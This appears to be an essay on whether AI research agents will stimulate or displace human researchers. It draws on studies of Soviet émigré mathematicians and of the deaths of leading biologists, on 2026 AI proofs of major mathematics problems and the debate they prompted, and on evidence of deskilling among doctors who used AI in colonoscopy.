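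A superhuman AI designing a game would still need to know which players the game should reward for studying it. Noughts and crosses is dull for adults because they soon learn to play it perfectly, and a game that still challenges AlphaZero might be incomprehensible to people. If the game is for people, the AI could try to predict what they would enjoy, but people would have to play it for years before anyone could check whether they found it worth that much of their lives.

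## When stronger researchers or tools entered a science, did others do more or less?

Professional Go players improved after programs surpassed them, but scientists compete differently, for jobs, grants, journal space and the chance to solve a problem first. A stronger newcomer can give other scientists ideas that lead them to do more research (stimulation), or drive them from a topic or out of research (displacement).

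Strong researchers tend to join fields that are already doing well, which makes it hard to tell which effect is larger. Economists have therefore studied events that added strong researchers to a field, or removed them, for reasons unrelated to the field's prospects. The collapse of the Soviet Union brought hundreds of mathematicians to the United States within a few years, and the early deaths of leading biologists left gaps in the topics they had dominated. These events involved people, so they are a guide to the effects of AI agents only where the same causes are at work.

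### Soviet mathematicians in America

Soviet mathematics grew apart from Western mathematics after 1936, when a political campaign accused the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his main results for foreign journals. From then on, Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Russian and in Soviet journals. By the 1980s, Soviet and American mathematicians had very different specialities. Americans wrote about three times as many papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians wrote 40% more than Americans on integral equations and only 6% as many in statistics.

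After the Soviet Union collapsed, nearly a tenth of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. From 1992 to 2008 these émigrés published an average of 27 papers each, compared with seven for the Americans who were already there. This somewhat overstates the difference in productivity, because the émigré group includes only people who published after 1992, while the American group includes many who had stopped publishing.

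The economists Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, measured how the émigrés affected 29,392 American mathematicians. For each American, they calculated how closely the person's mix of fields before 1990 matched the Soviet mix. On their main measure of overlap, 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. They then compared each person's output before and after 1992. In simplified form:

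*papers in a year = the person's usual output + effects of the year and of experience + θ × overlap (from 1992 only)*

Here θ is the number of papers a year that someone with complete overlap gained or lost compared with someone with none. Americans with a lot of overlap could learn most from the émigrés but also faced the most competition from them, so θ would be positive if learning mattered more and negative if competition did. θ was −0.13, a loss of about 2.2 papers over 17 years, or roughly a third of what the average American published in that time. But complete overlap was rare. American doctoral supervisors had an average overlap of 0.09, which implies a loss of only about 0.2 papers. The result held up when Borjas and Doran allowed each field its own trend, so it probably doesn't reflect a general decline in the fields that Soviet mathematicians favoured.

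Americans in the quarter with the most overlap also produced nearly a fifth fewer papers that ranked among the most-cited 10% of their year, while those in the quarter with the least overlap showed no clear change. Overlap made people more likely to stop publishing altogether, though this effect was clear only among those in the first ten years of their careers. The data can't show whether they had stopped writing papers or could no longer get them published.

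The Americans did learn from the newcomers. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, said in 1990 that Soviet visitors had brought "a totally fresh set of insights and results". One of them was helping with a problem that had stumped Diaconis for 20 years. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled. But none of this led to a clear increase in the total amount of mathematics. Borjas and Doran used each group's record before 1992 to predict how many papers it would have published in the following years:

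| Group | Predicted papers a year, 1992–1999 | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in the middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés in the United States | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The difference between the two totals is small enough to be chance. A second calculation, running to 2008, puts the actual total slightly above the prediction, which could also be chance. The émigrés seem to have replaced American papers more than they added to them. But the replacement can't have been one for one, because the most exposed Americans published 1,047 fewer papers a year than predicted and the émigrés wrote only 371. An American who lost a research post might have stopped publishing completely, and Soviet mathematicians who had stayed at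 home were now competing for space in the same journals.

Counting papers also doesn't measure their quality. Citations to work done in the United States were slightly higher than predicted, but again the difference could be due to chance. Borjas and Doran see a plausible but weak case that American mathematics lost some theorems and gained slightly more interesting ones. They add that a theorem nobody proved might have become the foundation of a more important one.

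### Who changed topic

A mathematician who faces new competition can also move to another topic. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, treat such moves as evidence of how mathematicians themselves judged the effect of the émigrés. Moving is costly, because it means learning new techniques and finding new collaborators. For someone who had originally chosen a field that Soviet mathematicians favoured, leaving it makes sense only if:

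*loss from competition − gain from new ideas > cost of moving*

If many people left a field, the competition must have hurt them considerably more than the new ideas helped them. If the ideas had helped more, people from other fields should have moved in. This reasoning assumes that mathematicians go where they expect to be most productive, but someone who left out of curiosity would look the same in the data.

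Many Americans moved out of the largest Soviet fields. Among those whose first paper was in one of the ten largest, the chance that a later paper would be outside all ten rose from 30–35% in the 1980s to about 50% by 2005. After adjusting for experience and for differences between individuals, Borjas and Doran estimate that the émigrés' arrival raised that chance by about 12 percentage points, compared with people who had started elsewhere. Hardly any Americans moved into the Soviet fields. Those who had started elsewhere wrote about a fifth of their papers in the Soviet fields before the collapse, and slightly fewer afterwards.

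People at the start of their careers also avoided these fields. In 1989, 32.7% of American mathematicians' first papers were in them, and by 2007 only about 22% were. The share also fell in other countries, but by about 5.5 percentage points less.

The most prolific Americans, who published about 3.5 papers a year or more (roughly the top 1%), were hardly more likely to leave their field than before. Moving doesn't seem to have been harder for them, since they took less time than others to publish in a new field. Borjas and Doran therefore think this group gained enough from the émigrés' ideas to make up for the competition.

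Moving took everybody else a long time. Before 1992, Americans who left the Soviet fields for the first time published their first paper outside those fields an average of 2.3 years after their previous paper. Afterwards, the average gap was 5.1 years. Some of the delay may have come before they decided to move, since people who were struggling to publish had more reason to look for another topic.

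### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die, not because they change their minds. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea on 452 eminent life scientists in the United States who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. If a dominant researcher keeps others away from a topic, others should start working on it after that researcher dies.

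Azoulay and colleagues started from papers that each scientist had led in the last five years of life. For each paper, they used the PubMed database to list the articles with the most similar keywords, titles and abstracts, and treated that list as a small subfield. For example, a paper on spore formation in yeast from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had 72 related articles. The method produced 3,076 subfields that had lost a leader, which they compared with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. The two groups followed similar trends until the deaths.

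After a scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group. People who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more, and this increase grew until, after five years, it offset the co-authors' decline. The increase was concentrated in influential work. The number of non-collaborators' papers that ended up in the most-cited 1% of their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter didn't increase.

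Most of this growth came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than from the dead scientist's established rivals. They worked on the subfield's central questions but brought ideas from elsewhere. Papers that cited nothing from the subfield increased by about 14%, while papers that cited at least some of its earlier work did not increase.

Few of the scientists who died could have kept these outsiders away by blocking their grants or papers. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three were journal editors. Outsiders moved in mainly after the deaths of the most highly cited scientists. Most likely, they had chosen other topics because they expected to do badly against such a prominent figure. Fewer outsiders also seemed to enter where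 the remaining researchers formed a close group or the scientist's former co-authors sat on grant panels, although these comparisons are less certain.

The outsiders' total output did not rise, so their papers in the new subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues can't tell whether science gained from this shift. The subfields that grew most after a scientist's death were also those where that scientist's own work had been losing momentum. A leader who was still making rapid progress might have discouraged outsiders just as much while contributing more than the outsiders would have.

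### Whether jobs, journals and attention can grow

In both cases, the total amount of research hardly changed. This is unsurprising, because neither event brought more money or many more posts. American mathematics departments that award PhDs had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 in 1994–95. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations to help Soviet mathematicians settle into American mathematics, and every one refused.

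A comparison of countries suggests that papers can displace researchers even when their authors live abroad and take nobody's job, so AI agents could displace researchers without needing professorships. Israel received 122 Soviet mathematicians, Japan seven and China none. Borjas and Doran found that mathematicians whose interests overlapped with the émigrés' lost more output in countries that received more émigrés relative to their size, and also in countries whose mathematicians published mostly in internationally shared journals. The pattern is clearest among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, which is a small sample.

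AI agents could make competition for readers much worse. Suppose the people in a field write 1,000 papers a year and have time to read 500. If agents add 9,000 papers of the same quality, and people choose what to read on quality alone, only about 50 of the 500 papers they read will be by other people. A journal could publish all 10,000 papers online at little cost, but people wouldn't have more time to read them. If an AI system summarised the papers so that people could cover more of them, human authors would have more readers but no larger share of readers' attention.

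Better researchers need not displace others where demand for research can grow. A drug company that gets more good ideas from AI may hire more people to test them. Borjas and Doran warn that universities are an unusual labour market, because tenure and a nearly fixed number of posts limit what anyone can gain from new arrivals. The same arrivals might have had very different effects elsewhere. But a laboratory with a fixed budget could pay for AI agents by employing fewer people.

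### Whether newcomers work on old questions or open new ones

The émigrés mostly kept to what they knew. In the 1990s they published 41% of their papers in the ten largest Soviet fields, compared with 31% for the Americans, so they added most to topics Americans were already working on. The outsiders in the study by Azoulay and colleagues also worked on existing questions, but they brought new ideas to them after the field's dominant scientist died.

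Current agents seem likely to crowd people in the same way, since the ideas that Tang and Yang analysed were less varied than human papers and stayed closer to the work they started from. A superhuman system that chose its own problems might displace human researchers less if it moved away from the problems that interest us. It could stimulate human research if it opened a new field and left people plenty to do there.

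People would need time to take up that work. Mathematicians who left the Soviet fields after 1992 took an average of five years to publish their first paper outside those fields. If agents can solve the accessible problems in a new field within months, few people will have learned enough to contribute by then.

An AI system could also discourage people from working on questions it isn't working on itself. The biologists seem to have kept others away mainly by being formidable, and each dominated only a few small subfields. If a system can solve almost any problem it is given, a researcher may hesitate to spend years on one that a colleague could hand to the system tomorrow. Outsiders moved in after the biologists died, but an AI system doesn't die, and its successor will probably be stronger.

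### Whether others can learn what the newcomers know

Making results available doesn't ensure that people learn from them. American organisations had been translating Soviet scientific journals into English since 1949. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had discovered a new radiation belt around the earth, but Soviet rockets had found it in 1959, and English translations of the reports had appeared in 1960 and 1961. American mathematicians likewise cited older Soviet papers much more after 1990, when they could talk to people who knew the work.

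Among the Americans whose research overlapped most with the émigrés', those who never wrote a paper with an émigré produced about 19% fewer papers in the most-cited 5% of their year, while those who did showed no decline. Students with a Soviet supervisor went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. These comparisons may exaggerate the benefit of working with émigrés, who probably chose strong co-authors and attracted strong students. Borjas and Doran also cite research by Fabian Waldinger, which found that when scientists left Germany in the Nazi era, the doctoral students they left behind suffered but their former colleagues did not.

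Few Americans had this opportunity, as only 2.8% ever wrote a paper with an émigré and about 3% of doctoral students had one as a supervisor. AI could give every researcher a collaborator and every student a tutor, which is the best reason to expect it to stimulate research more than the émigrés did. A researcher who controls such a system can also use it as a tool, so that its results add to the researcher's own work instead of competing with it.

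But some of the co-authors' advantage would disappear if everyone had it. Only 5% of papers can be in the most-cited 5%, so a collaborator who helps one mathematician's paper reach that group displaces someone else's. One person's gain in understanding doesn't reduce anyone else's. People will get that benefit only if the system's knowledge can be taught, and the chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas learned some of them but by no means all.

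### Few newcomers, working at a human pace

The émigrés were few, and although they published more than most American mathematicians, they worked at a human pace. Weighted by how much they published, they increased the supply of mathematicians in the United States by 3.4%. Borjas and Doran compared the United States with the rest of the world and estimated that each 1% increase in supply made mathematicians in the affected fields 2.2 percentage points more likely to work outside them. If that relationship held at any scale, AI agents that doubled the supply would raise this likelihood by 220 percentage points, which is impossible. AI may have an effect in the same direction, but we can't extrapolate its size from this estimate.

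Displaced mathematicians could also move to fields with fewer émigrés. The émigrés' share of American papers rose to about 12% in the ten fields where Soviet mathematicians had been relatively strongest, but stayed below 4% in the ten where American mathematicians had been relatively strongest. If AI agents become strong in every field at about the same time, changing fields will protect researchers much less, and more of them may leave research instead.

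When some American mathematicians stopped publishing in the 1990s, Soviet émigrés published in their place. The émigrés understood their own theorems, taught students and became colleagues. If AI agents take the place of researchers who stop publishing next time, the number of papers could hold steady or rise while fewer people understand them.

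## What has happened in mathematics since AI began solving its leading problems?

In 2026 AI systems solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians are therefore among the first researchers to find out what happens when machines outdo them at work their profession especially admires. The main results so far are:

| Date in 2026 | Problem | Who posed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
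| May | Unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart | Paul Erdős, 1946 | An OpenAI model disproved it |
| July | Jacobian conjecture, about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another | Ott-Heinrich Keller, 1939 | A counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable disproved it in three or more dimensions |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down | Jean Leray, 1934 | OpenAI announced a solution |
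| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture, about how long waves can stay sharply focused | Christopher Sogge, 1991 | OpenAI published its model's proof |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude |
| 4 December | Smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, about whether spaces that match a sphere continuously must also match it smoothly | Grew out of a question Henri Poincaré asked in 1904 | An OpenAI model disproved it |

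People posed all six problems, between 35 and 167 years before AI systems settled them.

### How the laboratories chose their targets

A person chose the Riemann hypothesis as a target. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since he was a student. He says that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

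OpenAI has worked on a much larger scale. On 6 October it published 722 papers on 372 open problems, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that it had given its model about 4,000 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI explains that it tests unreleased models on mathematics to develop tools for scientists, but it does not explain how it picked the problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that 90 of the solved problems were on a list of the "top 500" open problems that AI systems had drawn up. The AI systems that made the list judged which existing problems were important, but did not pose new ones.

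A company's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it chose its problems. The October release covers about 9% of the problems OpenAI tried, while an earlier announcement gave a rate of 45%. A Mathstodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get ten solutions it released in August, which would be a rate of 2%.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, addresses who sets the subject's direction. In it, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) describe mathematicians' freedom to shape their own research as a key source of the discipline's strength. They fear that as technology companies become more involved, questions will get priority because they suit automation rather than because experts consider them significant. They also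 warn that tight university budgets push researchers into working with companies on unequal terms.

The results so far only partly support this fear, because the best-known targets were problems that mathematicians already thought important. But the model solved only some of the problems it was given, and mathematicians now have hundreds of papers to read on the topics where it succeeded. If grants and jobs shift to those topics, automation will have changed the direction of mathematics, even if people posed every problem on OpenAI's list.

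It is too early to tell whether any question posed by an AI system will become central to mathematics. A question becomes central when a lot of other work depends on it, which usually takes years. Sogge posed the local smoothing conjecture in 1991, and mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case only in 2019. AI could also create new topics by accident. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the key to the AI proof of the full conjecture is a newly constructed auxiliary equation. That equation would become a new topic if mathematicians began to study it for its own sake.

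### Solved problems as a proxy

At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Terence Tao lectured on what mathematicians want from research, whatever AI turns out to be able to do. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), the essay based on the lecture, lists goals such as solving problems, building theories, understanding the world, training the next generation and creating things of lasting beauty.

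These goals used to advance together. Someone who solved a hard problem might invent a new technique. Other researchers would take it up, teach it to students and write textbooks about it, and it might prove useful elsewhere. Mathematicians could therefore use solved problems as a proxy for most of the other things they wanted.

Tao thinks AI is especially likely to trigger Goodhart's law, for two reasons. Generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, so it is good at exploiting the gap between a measure and what it measures. AI companies also have a financial incentive to pursue achievements they can measure and advertise. The first reason doesn't apply to a proof that has passed a computer check, because such a proof is correct. But even a correct proof may not lead to the techniques, students and textbooks that used to follow.

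Tao starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and keeps adding what this proxy leaves out, until he has five stages that lead from an open problem to settled theory. The table below applies these stages to the Riemann hypothesis, using the accounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

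| Stage | Why it is needed | The Riemann hypothesis in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof | The problem is open | Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November |
| Verifying it | Many claimed proofs are wrong | Independent mathematicians checked its 17 million lines of Lean by the next day |
| Explaining it | A correct proof may be incomprehensible | Alpöge's attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" |
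| Digesting and accepting it | Other mathematicians have to use the ideas in their own work | They could use the result, but had no readable proof to study |
| Making it part of the standard theory | The first proof is seldom the best one to teach | This has to wait for the two stages before it |

Tao considers the last stage the slowest and the most valuable. He expects proofs to pile up at every stage after the first, because AI speeds up finding proofs more than it speeds up the later stages. Scientific American reports that journal editors are already receiving more AI proofs than they can vet.

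Better writing by AI would help, but Tao warns that an explanation can be too smooth. People writing up a proof tend to leave signs of what they found hard, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. As a young man, Tao filled a difficult 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through it. But Tao was an exceptional reader, and others might have learned more from a clearer text.

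He suggests that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has verified the proof. This is a sensible test of whether a result has added to human understanding, but it is too strict for people who only need to know that something is true. Many theorems in number theory assume some form of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on them even though nobody has a readable proof of the hypothesis.

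Results can also become outdated before people digest them. The October release included a 199-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Both versions limit how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from the standard estimate. Ignoring smaller factors, the limits are:

*October result: x^(7/8)*

*Riemann hypothesis: x^(1/2)*

For primes below 10¹⁶, the October result allows an error of about 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ under the full hypothesis. Leech and colleagues called the October result unprecedented if true, but Alpöge's proof surpassed it 45 days later. The October paper is no longer needed for the best bound on the primes, but its method may still be worth studying because it contains a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers with a given property.

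### Are good problems running out?

In four posts on the social network Mathstodon on 8 September, Tao (2026) expanded on a recent warning that mathematicians and AI systems are using up good open problems faster than anyone can replace them. People can invent endless problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but hardly any of these would teach anybody anything. Tao compares mathematics to a country that is short of drinking water although it is surrounded by ocean.

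Suppose that mathematicians start with 1,000 good problems, and each solution suggests *g* new ones on average. If *g* is less than 1:

*problems solved before they run out = 1,000 ÷ (1 − g)*

If *g* is 0.9, the supply lasts for 10,000 solutions, and if *g* is 0.5, it lasts for 2,000. If *g* is 1 or more, the supply never runs out. Solving problems faster uses up the supply sooner but doesn't change the total number of solutions. The greater danger is therefore that AI will lower *g*. People often find new problems by studying a solution and asking where its method stops working, which they can't do with a proof they can't read. AI systems could instead raise *g* if they were good at finding the next questions themselves.

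The calculation treats a good problem as equally good for everyone, but Tao also counts a problem as poor if it is too easy or too hard to learn from. A problem that a machine can solve in three hours may stop being worth a doctoral student's time even while it remains unsolved. AI may also make some formerly hopeless problems solvable, but they may still be too hard for people to learn from.

In the third post, Tao (2026) argues that identifying a promising problem is now the scarce and precious part of research. He says even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has matured. This gives researchers a reason to keep their best ideas secret, which would undo centuries of open science. If he is right, research taste has become more valuable to mathematics, but people who have it may get less credit for it once they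 share a problem.

*Math 2.0*, a later set of slides by Tao (2026), is more reassuring about how much work is left. It notes that most frontier problems remain unsolved even after enormous spending on computing, and that there is no limit to how hard problems can be. OpenAI's October figures support this, since its model failed on about nine problems in ten. But a problem isn't necessarily a good one for people to work on just because it is too hard for AI.

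### The medallists' declaration and its critics

Three days after these posts, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They object to how AI companies use famous problems as a benchmark. Solving such a problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and warn that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas.

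They also complain that companies rush out announcements without isolating the new ideas or crediting earlier work, and argue that AI's ideas will never fully develop unless mathematicians are willing to work on them. They still say AI could enhance real mathematical study, depending on the people who control it. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao himself had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier.

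Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, tells a story that supports the signatories. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that the difference between two cubes is never itself a cube. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

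*cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125*

*differences: 7, 19, 37, 61*

*differences again: 12, 18, 24*

*and again: 6, 6*

He found that *n*th powers always end in a constant row in this way, with every entry equal to *n*! (1 × 2 × … × *n*). This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but he later understood the topic much better than if he had only been taught it.

Gowers disagrees with the signatories about what mathematics is for. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems to gain understanding to those who seek understanding to solve problems. He counts himself among the many whose attitude the declaration seems to call wrong, and thinks this variety has been good for mathematics. This is a fair objection to ranking understanding first for everyone, but it doesn't make the companies' work any less disruptive, since people who love solving problems may lose the most when AI solves them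 first.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that what counts as understanding has always changed, from geometric constructions to symbols, algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, so he sees nothing wrong with building on verified machine proofs. He compares the change to GPS, which made the hard-won skill of finding longitude unnecessary.

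Nguyen is right that no mathematician understands everything they rely on. But people wrote the classification, so each part had an author who could explain it, while there may be no one who can explain long stretches of the Riemann proof. The comparison with GPS also works best for results that people want to apply, since a sailor only needs to know where the ship is.

Like Sussman, Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher whose reply appeared with Nguyen's, points to the incentives mathematicians created themselves. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it very efficiently. Tao had already called in his essay for less emphasis on being first to a proof and more on explaining and refereeing, a change mathematicians could make whatever the companies do.

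### Will AI choose the questions too?

Most of the declaration's argument assumes that people will keep supplying much of the understanding and many of the new questions. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, however, predicts that AI will also excel at making conjectures and choosing definitions. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) reports that the AI systems he has worked with already produce beautiful new ideas, which goes well beyond quickly carrying out arguments that a strong researcher would understand.

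A sceptic could answer by pointing to the gap that Kapoor and colleagues see between easily verified tasks and open-ended ones. Tao's slides describe a similar gap within mathematics, where people agree about which proofs are correct but not about which results are interesting.

This is a good reason to doubt that skill at proving theorems brings skill at choosing them, but developers might still be able to train a system to choose well. A useful definition shortens many later proofs, and a computer can measure by how much. Developers could reward a system for creating concepts that it keeps reusing, although those concepts might help machines and mean little to people.

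The October results show some skill at finding unexpected routes to a goal. In one paper, the model proves in 62 pages that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had answered the same question for whole numbers in 1970, but were stuck on fractions because they could not find a suitable formula to pick out the whole numbers among them. The model's proof doesn't need one. It shows impressive tactical taste, but people had supplied the goal, so results of this kind can't settle whether Tsimerman is right about AI's ability to find new goals.

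### Stimulation and displacement so far

In November Quanta Magazine reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI. The figure shows that many mathematicians use AI, but not whether they are doing more or better work. The Leiden Declaration had asked authors to disclose their tools, so the figure also partly reflects how willing they are to do so.

New work that builds on AI proofs would be better evidence that they stimulate research. Leech and colleagues point to a follow-up to the October result on primes, and to four more papers that cite it. But those four belong to the same OpenAI release, so they aren't evidence that people are inquiring more.

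One result announced on 26 October may give people a lot of work. OpenAI's model disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which held, roughly, that no algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles without taking exponentially longer as they grow. 杨 explains that hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to argue that other tasks are hard. Researchers now need to find out how much faster those tasks can be done. OpenAI asked three experts to lead the checking and explanation of the disproof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people who proposed the hypothesis.

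OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts have to turn into understanding. OpenAI has also promised to fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI. This could stimulate a lot of human research, but on topics a company has chosen, which is close to what the Leiden group feared.

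Other signs of stimulation are anecdotal. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He was "stunned" and called the solutions deeply creative. His experience suggests that AI can show researchers new uses for their own ideas, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

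The evidence about motivation and careers is also anecdotal. Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, recalls a student who came to office hours the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement and asked to talk about it because "I really need some therapy". Another no longer felt like making any effort, since models could do everything with a prompt. Gowers says his group in Cambridge studied how people prove theorems partly in order to teach computers to do it, and has lost that motivation because language models learned without the group's help. He still finds the question interesting and hasn't stopped working on it.

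Sahai remembers fellow undergraduates who understood new mathematics more slowly than the best students. Almost all of them gave up the idea of a research career. He expects every mathematician to learn how it feels to be unable to keep up. His memories are of competition between people, but they suggest that being outpaced can drive people away even when they can do the work.

Mathematicians' public responses seem less gloomy than these stories. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, finds the responses on mathematicians' blogs generally positive and encouraging, although everyone expects their working lives to change. This is one reader's impression, and students who have quietly lost interest are unlikely to have written a response.

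Better evidence about careers will take time. Borjas and Doran needed many years of publication records to measure how Soviet émigrés affected American mathematicians, and most of the 2026 results are less than four months old. Applications to many American doctoral programmes are due in December and January, so the first students to decide after seeing these results are only now applying.

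## Can people keep good judgement if AI does most of the research?

Students who begin a doctorate in 2027 will have to learn to choose research problems while AI systems solve many of the problems they might have practised on. Their judgement will matter even if AI systems choose better, because people still have to decide what research is for and notice when a system's plans don't serve that purpose.

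### How researchers learn taste

Researchers acquire taste mainly by attempting problems and finding out which ones were worth the effort. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes how doctoral students in computing learn what tends to go wrong with an existing method by spending weeks rebuilding it, and learn to tell a real advance from a small variation by writing a survey of earlier papers from scratch. Both jobs are tedious, and students can now give them to an AI agent.

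Students see how only a few of their own choices turn out, so they also learn from supervisors who have seen many more projects fail. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) describes mentorship as the apprenticeship that passes scientific judgement from one generation to the next. Mentorship works best when people talk openly about unfinished work. But Litt reports in *The End of Mathematics* (2026) that several colleagues are now unwilling to discuss theirs, because models can almost reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas.

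Solving problems also teaches mathematicians which concepts they need. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who cares most about definitions but thinks "it is impossible to find the right definitions by pure thought". Mathematicians have to find a problem that nobody can make progress on without a new concept. Someone who is given a finished proof can learn the concept from it, but may not learn to recognise such problems.

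Bessis's own work suggests that people don't have to do all the solving themselves. He ranks one theorem as his second-best result although it was easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it simple to state. He never wrote out the hundreds of pages of routine detail, and an AI agent could probably have written them without depriving him of any insight. But he already knew the field well, and a beginner who left those pages to an agent might never develop a sense of what should be true.

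Koberda (2026), in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, distinguishes productive from premature offloading of mental work. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), Kontorovich says that it makes sense to use a forklift to load a truck, but not to lift weights at a gym. He compares solving an open problem to loading the truck, and doing homework to lifting the weights. Koberda replies that mathematicians in training have to get stronger and move the load at the same time. If so, the fastest way to finish a thesis may train the student poorly.

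### Skills after AI help

Some of the best evidence on loss of skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen, and the doctors used it on some days but not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the change. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it.

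The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the clinics. The later patients were slightly younger, for example, though the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The Norwegian figures below show how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across, so they aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

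| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors appeared to improve between the first period and the last because the three who had found polyps least often at the start did few colonoscopies in the last period. The improvement disappears after adjustment for differences between the doctors. With so few colonoscopies, the trial could have missed a modest change in either direction. It would also have missed a decline confined to very small polyps.

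Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for a hospital whose AI system breaks down for a month, but researchers will probably go on using AI, so their loss of skill could last for their whole careers.

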